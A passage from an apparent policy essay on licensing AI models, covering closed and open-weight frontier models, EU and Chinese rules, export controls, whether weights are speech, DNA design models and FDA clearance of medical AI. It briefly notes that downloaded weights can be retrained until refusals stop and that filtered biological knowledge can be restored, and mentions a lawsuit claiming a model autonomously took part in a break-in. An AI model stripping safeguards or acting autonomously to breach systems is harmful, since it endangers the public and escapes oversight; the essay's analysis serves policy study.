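Many critics of the June letter want Congress to give the government clear power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic itself said officials should "have the ability to block unsafe deployments" under a fair and transparent law. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the government restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It lists two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

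But a law with good procedures would still give officials enormous influence over a few companies. The Center worries that an administration could give one party's national committee early access to a model and deny it to the other's. Courts could correct that, but perhaps only after the election. If officials wrongly blocked a company's model, the company might win its case only after competitors had overtaken it. A review law might also conflict with the First Amendment, since the encryption cases never settled how far the government can license software. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, quotes a writer who supports some regulation of the companies themselves but argues for challenging the 2026 controls in court.

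Audits would still let developers decide whether to release a model. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the United States should require verifiable evidence before accepting AI's high-stakes outputs, rather than accept them on "institutional faith".

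A company could still release a model despite an alarming audit, or choose a lenient auditor. Audits are more powerful if somebody else acts on them, as insurers did when they checked buildings against the electrical code. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorize private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse, which gives developers a strong reason to take part. But victims would lose a remedy, and certifiers competing for business might lower their standards.

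Others would rather strengthen legal liability than limit it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, lists "robust legal liability" as one of the only ways to reduce the harm. Plaintiffs are already testing existing law. In a proposed California class action over the Hugging Face break-in, they argue that OpenAI can't escape responsibility just because its model acted autonomously. Anthropic has warned prospective investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

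The leading developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so they can pay for much larger accidents than most of the firms in Shavell's analysis, but they couldn't pay for a pandemic or a long national blackout. Victims of a cyberattack may also never find out which model the attacker used. Liability is therefore much better suited to frequent, traceable harms than to the disasters that prompted the June order.

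The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Its supporters argue that nobody should build a system people may be unable to control, and that testing it after it is built could be too late.

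An article in Reason magazine argued that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. Congress could address this objection by defining the traits more narrowly, and Casar has since prioritized a smaller ban on AI that builds better AI. Foreign competition is a harder problem, since an American ban would not stop a Chinese developer. The ban could still reduce the danger if American companies are well ahead, or if it made an international agreement easier to reach, but it would also shrink any American lead.

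### Why approving a model is harder than approving a drug

People who want mandatory review often suggest an agency like the FDA. A drug company needs the FDA's permission to start testing in people. It then usually runs three phases of trials, with dozens, then hundreds, and often thousands of volunteers, before the agency decides whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Because the FDA can refuse, companies produce evidence they might otherwise never pay to collect.

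Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They use "approval regulation" for any system in which a license depends on experiments that meet a minimum standard. Such a system works best when officials can define the product, know roughly which harms to look for and hold one company responsible.

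Frontier AI fits these conditions poorly. Developers update models after release and customers connect them to new tools, so it is unclear what an agency would be approving. Nobody can list all the possible harms beforehand, and some would fall on people who never used the model. Several companies may also share in building and deploying it. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation, but think governments could first learn from lighter rules and better tests.

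AI tests are also harder to interpret statistically than drug trials. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, because at that rate there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no cases (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). This inference holds if later patients resemble those in the trial. Testing an AI model with 3,000 typical prompts gives no such assurance, because attackers search for the unusual prompt that defeats its safeguards.

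The hacking benchmark is a better basis for approving a model than a general judgment that the model is safe. It measures one ability, testers can repeat it, and each closed model has a developer who can act on the result. The approval would still need to lapse if the developer substantially changed the model.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses, so the law would not have to define the product. A developer's safety duties would then continue through every update and cover models it uses only internally. But a small company with a very efficient training method could build a dangerous model and fall outside the law.

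### Europe and China

The EU imposes continuing duties, such as assessing risks and reporting incidents, instead of requiring approval. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of the largest models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

China focuses on services that the public can use. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. This is legally a registration, but in practice officials test the service and can delay it, so it works much like an individual license. Baidu waited for approval before opening its chatbot to the general public, about two weeks after the rules took effect. By the end of 2024, 302 services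 had registered. The rules don't cover research or internal business tools that the public can't use.

Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, companies need at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, many of them political, and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and may refuse no more than 5% of the second. The second test discourages developers from passing the first with a model that refuses almost everything.

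| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a closed model under the rules | Hacking ability, on a classified benchmark | Training compute or official designation | Offering a service to the public |
| Main concern | Cyberattacks | Large-scale risks to safety and rights | Political and other prohibited content |
| Does the developer wait for approval? | Not by law, but OpenAI did | No | Yes, in practice |
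| Can officials withdraw the model later? | They did in June, on disputed legal grounds | Yes | Yes |

The Chinese system shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services before the public gets them. It provides much less evidence on whether reviewers could catch dangerous hacking skills in a model, because checking its answers to political questions is far easier. The EU's published duties give developers more certainty than the American framework, but the European Commission may have to act after a dangerous model is in use.

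### Closed models and the seven criteria

| Criterion | Closed frontier models |
|---|---|
| Concentration of hazard | Potentially very high, but hard to estimate |
| Bottleneck | Strong: a few developers, who need many advanced chips |
| Verifiability | Good for whether a model is on sale, poor for everything it can do |
| Outside availability | Growing, because foreign developers are outside the American system |
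| Separability | Low for the skill, better for the customer: finding a flaw helps both attack and defense, but a developer can choose who gets access |
| Benefit of wide use | Very large |
| Reversibility | High for access, low for what users have already copied or learned |

Closed models are much easier to license than encryption was in the 1990s. Officials can find the developers, and Anthropic's shutdown showed that a company can withdraw a model worldwide almost at once. The government could not have withdrawn PGP that way. But Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot don't need Washington's permission to release a model, so American licensing provides mostly temporary protection.

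The value of that time depends on how far ahead the licensed models are. Suppose a new model would cause harm of 100 a year without a license, a license prevents 80% of that harm, and reviewing the model results in a loss to society of 25 from forgone benefits and administration. If an equally capable model appears outside the licensing system after six months, the license has prevented harm of 40, for a net benefit of 15. If it appears after two months, the license has prevented harm of only about 13, which is less than the loss from the review. The license breaks even at a lead of just under four months.

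Being able to withdraw access also weakens the case for reviewing every model in advance, at least where harm would build up gradually. Waiting for evidence is riskier with models that are skilled at hacking, because attackers might steal data or foreign companies might distill the model before anyone intervened. Giving defenders a short period of early access to those models makes sense, but it doesn't require a secret standard. Nuclear regulators publish how many grams of material put a site in their strictest category, so a company can check before it builds anything.

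## Open-weight models

When Anthropic shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, every customer lost them at once. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because users run their own copies. A government that wants to keep such a model from spreading has to act before the developer publishes it.

### Why a release is permanent

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone had posted them on a public message board. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people had already downloaded the files and kept sharing them.

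Models have grown much larger since then but are still easy to copy. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the file takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable disk and takes just over three hours to download on a fast home connection. Running the model is harder because the weights alone would fill the memory of 18 H100 chips, so most users rent servers or pay a company to host it.

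A developer that publishes a model's weights also can't see how people use the model. A company that sells access can notice that an account is probing a hospital's network and close the account, but the developer of an open-weight model may never learn that an attacker used it.

Many safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model's weights. The developer of a closed model can run filters on its servers to block dangerous requests and answers, but someone who downloads a model can run it without the filters. Developers also train models to refuse such requests, but someone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. When a weakness is found in a closed model's safeguards, the developer can fix it for everyone, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

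People want open models partly for the same reasons. No supplier can cut off a business that runs one. A hospital can analyze patient records without sending them to another company, and researchers can study the weights directly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that built speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and a Swiss public consortium that published its national model along with the training data. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes, "None of them asked permission." Mozilla campaigns for openness, but a slow or expensive license could easily have prevented these uses.

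### Marginal risk

A study that gets an open model to explain how a virus spreads proves little if a search engine can find the same explanation. What matters is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
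2. Estimate the risk that would exist without open models.
3. Consider the defenses that already exist against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that most had skipped some of them. The evidence was too limited to show how much risk open models added. However, the framework doesn't always support release. They concluded that open image generators had made the problem of fake sexual images of real people worse and that defenses were weak.

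The US government reached a similar position that July. President Biden had ordered a study of open weights in October 2023, and the Commerce Department's report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out restrictions later. The report recommended that the government monitor the risks, decide what evidence would be alarming and keep the ability to act. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the government still does not restrict publication.

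Judging each release by its marginal risk can miss a large total increase when models improve in small steps. Suppose each new open model raises expected annual harm by 5 units over the one before, and a reviewer approves any model that adds less than 10. The reviewer will approve every model, and after ten releases expected annual harm will have risen by 50 units. Comparing each model with the level of risk at a fixed earlier date, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the total increase.

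An open model may add risk even if it is no better at hacking than a closed model already on sale, because the closed model's developer can refuse requests and close accounts.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones on a general index of ability. For each open model, he counted the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score to the day the open model's weights became public.

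| Open-weight model | Developer | Delay when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model with a score of 337, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi's weights had been public for 29 days, so it was 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was about six months behind.

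Other methods give a similar average lag. Mozilla estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cites Epoch AI's figure of about four months. All of these estimates depend on the tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing models from different years on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was designed. The estimates also leave out models that companies use privately before selling them, so the leading laboratories' advantage is probably larger.

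In the earlier hypothetical example, licensing a closed model was worthwhile only if an equally capable model took almost four months or more to appear outside the licensing system. The delay was longer than that for Amazon Ergo, an American model, and shorter for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese one. Licensing could therefore be worthwhile if the only open models were American, but not while Chinese ones are also available.

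The gap may be wider in hacking. The British and American governments' testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. One of the two main tests in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used 41 real flaws in the software that runs programs on web pages in the Chrome browser. The most capable closed models turned about 20 of the flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 managed none.

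The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while a real company might well notice the failed attempts.

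The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards were still on, but they didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

Open models are also improving quickly. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from mistakes more reliably than GLM-5.2. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had scored above zero on one of the benchmarks the paper discusses.

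### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and published its weights by November 4. While training Kimi K3 further with much more reinforcement learning, Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability rose as this training increased. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the increase to security-related text in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

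Moonshot then compared this version with one trained without the removals. For each program tested, such as the Linux kernel, each model received the source code, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to take control of the program.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81% |
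| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). An attacker who can make more attempts might lose even less. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the published model would solve 89% of the tasks in four attempts, nearly as many as the version without the removals solved in three. In practice, more attempts may not help on some tasks.

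Hacking is probably hard to filter out because so much of it is ordinary programming. Training a model on how the Linux kernel manages memory gives it most of what it needs to recognize a mistake there. Moonshot also started from Kimi K3 after its initial training, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a developer left the material out of that training.

Filtering has worked better for biology, where danger depends more on particular facts that a developer can leave out. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological threats from the training data before training small models from scratch. The models lost much of that knowledge without becoming noticeably worse at other subjects, and they resisted substantial efforts to teach it back to them. They could still use the information when somebody supplied it in the prompt.

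Moonshot says its open releases shouldn't advance the most dangerous hacking ability available anywhere. According to Maier, the company said that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that defenders need open models, for instance to check old software that nobody has reviewed in years. But developers of closed models can watch for misuse, so DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open model, is the better comparison. It already scored higher, which suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro added less to the risk than its own score implies.

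### The American exemption

On August 4, 2026, White House officials told leading AI companies about their voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the framework exempts American open-weight models and asks for testing before release only from American developers of closed models with state-of-the-art hacking ability.

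*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) bases its account of the exemption on anonymous sources familiar with the policy. It describes an administration trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the country loses the technology race to China. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called for more American open models, partly so that the rest of the world wouldn't come to depend on Chinese ones.

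Open release is also easier to justify when it adds little marginal risk. In December 2026, the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one, which anybody could download, so delaying the American model for a review would have protected the public very little.

But the exemption reserves the closest review for models that a developer can still withdraw. Open models get no review, even though they can't be withdrawn and a test can prevent anything only in the weeks before publication. The exemption could also reward a company for publishing a model that it would otherwise have had to submit, although few companies would give away their main product to avoid a voluntary test.

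Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that exempt models might have to undergo review later if their abilities jump. Later review would work only if officials learned of the jump before the developer published the weights. Developers can't easily plan for such a review because, as Stan notes, the White House largely left smaller and open-source companies out of its August preview of the framework.

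### China's draft export controls

The most capable open models come from China, so whether such models keep appearing depends more on the Chinese government than on the American one. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to letting foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic, by contrast, treated online use as an export.

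The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

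Exempting published technology makes sense, because an export license can't bring it back. The harder case is a restricted model that nobody outside the company has seen. If posting its weights counts as an export, the developer may need permission first, even if the procedure is simple. Chinese officials could then stop a dangerous release before it happened.

They could also use that power for other purposes, such as keeping a valuable model from foreign competitors. A developer unsure of the rules might sell access online, which the draft does not cover, instead of publishing the model. Foreign businesses that rely on Chinese open models would keep the versions they had but might not get the next ones.

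### Are weights speech?

An American law requiring permission to publish weights would face a First Amendment challenge. The Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others told the Commerce Department in 2024 that courts might find export controls on publishing weights unconstitutional. They relied on rulings from the encryption cases that treated source code as speech.

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that source code earned protection because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. Weights, he argues, are billions of numbers that even an expert can't read, and their main purpose is to control what a computer does. He reads *Bernstein* as establishing only that code can be speech, not that it always is.

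Rozenshtein also borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's argument that padlocks aren't speech, even though giving somebody a padlock to take apart is an excellent way to explain how it works. If that made padlocks speech, almost any object or action would be speech, since everything conveys information about itself.

One reply is that weights are scientific data. Seismograph readings mean little to a person looking at them, but a government that banned their publication would be interfering with science. Rozenshtein finds the comparison partly persuasive but answers that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe the world. Researchers who study weights to learn how models work are an exception, but there are few of them compared with ordinary users.

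Rozenshtein concedes that people might have a right to use AI models, just as they have a right to buy video games. In 2024 he thought using them rarely required access to the weights, because most people used models online. That argument is weaker now because more people run open models themselves, and because the government showed in June 2026 that it could cut off online access to a model.

Even if weights are speech, the government could sometimes restrict them. In 2001, a federal appeals court ruled that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A court could treat a narrow rule about models with dangerous abilities the same way.

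Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether model weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. Safeguards such as a firm deadline and court review, which the encryption rules of the 1990s lacked, would give a law a better chance of surviving if courts decided that weights were speech, and would benefit applicants whatever the courts decided.

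### Where export controls could still act

American export rules generally don't apply to technology that its owner has published. Controlling an open model after its release would therefore require a change in the law, and would achieve little because foreigners would already have copies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

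Advanced chips are the most obvious thing to restrict, since doing so can slow the next release, though it does nothing about models already released. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If the accusation is right, the controls did not stop Moonshot from building the model, though they may have made it slower or more expensive to build.

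A government could also make it harder to distill American closed models. A foreign developer needs a very large number of a model's answers to train on, and the company selling access can look for customers collecting that many. Finally, the government could regulate the businesses that host open models. Kimi K3 is too large to run on an ordinary computer, and a company hosting it could verify its customers and watch for attacks, much as Anthropic does. A serious attacker could rent bare servers or use a host abroad, so this would mainly stop people with little money or skill. Regulating hosts would not affect smaller models, which run on a single machine.

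### Preventing the spread or preparing for it

In 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later worked on the marginal-risk framework, argued against licensing AI developers in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, so a government would have to monitor data centers to enforce it. As training became cheaper, the government would have to monitor more of them and would need help from nearly every other country. Training an image recognition model of a given quality had become 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, was trained on 384 chips over two months, which they estimated cost less than $1 million.

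They also argued that licensing would make some risks worse by leaving the field to a few companies. A flaw in one model could then affect thousands of products that relied on it. If many employers screened applicants with the same model, all of them might reject a person it misjudged. The companies would also have more influence over their regulators and over what people could say to chatbots.

Much of this has held up. Training costs have continued to fall, and Chinese developers publish strong models without an American license. But the leading open models still come from a small number of well-funded companies, and a government can find the companies on its own territory. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that licensing could gain some time, a few years at most. Whether that is worth the drawbacks of licensing depends on what people do with the time.

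A new ability usually appears first in a few expensive models and later in cheap ones that anyone can run. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare, for example by repairing software or improving the screening of DNA orders. Because Toner accepts that the ability will spread, her strategy doesn't require watching everyone who might build a model.

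How much defenders can do during the buffer matters more than its length. In the earlier example, software companies with early access to a model fixed 3% of their remaining flaws each day. At that rate, they would fix 86% over the 64 days of Kimi K3.1 Pro's delay. An organization that fixes only 0.5% a day would fix 27% in the same time, and an attacker may need just one of the remaining flaws.

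Organizations can be very slow to install security patches. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack spread through computers that hadn't installed it and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The attackers could act quickly because hackers had already stolen a tool for exploiting the flaw from the NSA and published it. An open-weight model that is good at hacking could help attackers write new tools just as quickly, and a patch can itself show them where the flaw is.

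For pathogens, the lag between closed and open models is probably too short to prepare defenses. Companies developed COVID-19 vaccines faster than any earlier vaccine, but the United States authorized the first ones about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. If open models trail by two to six months, a society can't wait to prepare until a closed model proves able to help design a new virus. It would have to build broad defenses beforehand, such as DNA screening and stockpiles of protective equipment, or keep that ability out of open models.

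Preparing and restricting can therefore support each other. A restriction that delays an open model by three months does almost no good unless hospitals use that time to update their computers.

### Open models and the seven criteria

| Criterion | Open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Concentration of hazard | Potentially very high for the strongest models, though usually some months after closed models reach the same ability |
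| Bottleneck | A few developers before release, only chips and hosting afterwards |
| Verifiability | Good for whether a developer has published a model, very poor for how people use it |
| Outside availability | High, because the strongest open models are Chinese |
| Separability | Low for hacking, perhaps better for biology if developers filter the training data |
| Benefit of wide use | Very large |
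| Reversibility | None after people have downloaded the weights |

The earlier two-year calculation favored licensing an irreversible technology before anybody knew how dangerous it was, but it assumed that the license would prevent 80% of the harm. If a similar Chinese model is already available and an American license prevents only 10%, the license produces a net loss of 22.5 in the first year, because it costs 25 and prevents 2.5 of expected harm. It wouldn't be worth renewing even if the technology proved dangerous, because it would prevent only 10 of harm a year at a cost of 25.

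An American review before publication would do the most good for an open model more dangerous than any already available to download. Amazon Ergo is probably not such a model, because it trails Kimi K3.1 Pro in general ability. But Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi's hacking skills, so Ergo could still be better at hacking, and officials would need to test that separately to be sure.

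## Specialized models and the licensing of uses

A license for a general-purpose model affects everything the model can do, from hacking to helping with homework. Many other AI models do only one kind of work, such as reading X-rays, driving a car or designing proteins. A government can often leave these models unlicensed and instead license what people do with them, or control a physical step that must follow.

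### Models that write DNA

A biological design model learns from DNA or proteins much as a language model learns from text. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, released the weights of one called Evo 2 in February 2025. Evo 2 reads a stretch of DNA and gives a probability to each of the four letters that could come next. Researchers can use these probabilities to judge a mutation:

*score = ln P(mutated sequence) − ln P(original sequence)*.

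If the model assigns the mutated sequence a twentieth of the original's probability, the score is about −3. A score well below zero often means the mutation is harmful, because evolution tends to remove harmful changes. These scores can help geneticists decide which of a patient's mutations deserve attention.

Such a model can also write new DNA, one letter at a time. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Such viruses might one day help treat infections that antibiotics can't.

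These models take far less computing to train than general ones because they don't have to cover subjects such as history, law or programming languages. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which took roughly 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²), or 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 1/45 of California's.

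Evo 2 is also one of the largest biological models. *GENERator* (2025) describes a DNA model that performs well without being extremely large or having prohibitive computing costs. ProteinMPNN, a popular tool for choosing the building blocks of a protein with a given shape, has fewer than two million parameters.

President Biden's order of October 2023 set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, requiring developers to report to the government if training used more than 10²³ operations. President Trump revoked the order a month before Evo 2 came out. The threshold would have covered Evo 2 but not ProteinMPNN. A threshold low enough to cover ProteinMPNN would also cover many student projects.

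### Restricting the data or the users

Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants) from its training data. They reported that the resulting model did no better than chance at predicting how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses.

Later evidence suggests this protection is fragile. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that further training could restore some of the missing ability, and that the published model already contained some relevant information. A developer therefore can't rely on filtering alone once the weights are public. The tests measured predictions, though, so they don't show that anyone could use Evo 2 to make a dangerous virus.

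Filtering is also voluntary. GENERator's developers left viral genomes out of its training data too, but they did so to focus on eukaryotes, and they suggest adding viruses in future work.

Some biosecurity researchers propose managed access, in which a developer checks who its users are and reserves the riskiest functions for those with a legitimate need. EvolutionaryScale did something similar in 2024 with its protein model ESM3. It removed viruses and toxins from the training data of a small version before publishing the weights, and offered larger versions online. Managed access is much weaker if approved users receive the weights, because the weights can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did.

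Offering a model only through an online service can hinder defenders too. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) uses Evo 2's internal calculations to look for signs of danger in DNA from mixed samples. Researchers can do this because they have the model's weights. They couldn't do it through a service that returned only finished answers.

Another proposal is to restrict a small part of the data, especially new measurements of how a pathogen's genes affect its ability to spread or cause disease. Few laboratories can produce such data, so controls could focus on them. But a restriction can't recall data already in public databases.

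The case for relying on DNA suppliers instead is that a design can't infect anyone unless somebody turns it into DNA. Screening DNA orders can catch a dangerous design no matter which model produced it, or even if a person copied it from a textbook.

Restricting models through managed access adds less protection when screening is better. If screening stops 80% of dangerous attempts and managed access independently stops 30%, together they stop 86% (1 − 0.2 × 0.7), only six percentage points more than screening alone. If screening stops 40%, managed access adds 18 points. The new American screening rules still leave gaps, which is some reason to restrict the most capable biological models.

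### How the FDA clears medical AI

The FDA licenses medical software for a stated use. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 AI devices on the agency's list that September, 1,230 of them for radiology. The devices on the list reached the market by three routes.

| Route | What it is for | What the company must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
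| 510(k) | Devices similar to one already on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to the earlier device | 1,553 |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | That the device is reasonably safe and effective | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | 21 |

The FDA's list probably undercounts AI medical devices. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the FDA compiles the list by searching public documents for AI-related terms, so it can miss a device whose summary doesn't use them.

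The 510(k) route, which 96% of the devices took, is much less demanding than the trials required for a new drug. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the route doesn't require a company to test the device on patients in advance. A company can instead run the software on old scans for which doctors already know the diagnosis. The earlier device with which a new one is compared may itself have qualified by comparison with a still older one, so weak evidence for one device can carry over to a long series of later ones.

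Software changes more often than most medical equipment, and a new review for every update would be slow. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can describe the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan with the original application, the company can make those changes without applying again. The plan works like a small general license inside an individual one. According to IntuitionLabs, 30 of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan.

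It would be much harder to write such a plan for a chatbot that can discuss any illness. By September 2026 the FDA hadn't authorized any device that used generative AI, according to Mesko. In a discussion paper that August, the FDA (2026) asked how it should regulate these devices and suggested judging them by how independently they act and how serious a wrong answer would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents companies that make such devices, supports that approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but warns that badly judged rules could delay useful tools.

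### Do cleared devices help patients?

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for clinical trials of every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices. Only three of the trials measured results that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy.

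Three out of 1,357 is very few, even though this method probably missed some trials and some devices, such as a program that only makes a scan sharper, don't need a trial of their effect on survival. The researchers found trials through registration numbers in the FDA's summaries, which might not include a trial that began after clearance.

Many of the accuracy studies are small. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices, and among the studies that reported their size, the median had 300 participants. If 30 of the 300 had the disease and the device detected 27 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

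*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether devices with better clinical evidence are recalled less often. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study, compared with 2.6% of those with one. But devices that combined software with hardware were recalled far more often than software alone, and devices with and without a study differed in other ways too. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that a typical device's chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study (with a range of roughly 2% to 17%) and 3.7% with one (roughly 1% to 13%). Both estimates were very uncertain.

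Leaving medical AI unlicensed is also dangerous. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the software company Epic supplied to more than half of American hospitals. An outside study found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. The program had not gone through FDA clearance, so its failure is a better argument for extending FDA review than for abandoning it.

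### Driverless cars in California

California licenses self-driving cars in stages. Since 2014, companies have needed a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test them with a driver behind the wheel. PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules* (2018) reported that permits for driverless testing and public use would follow that April.

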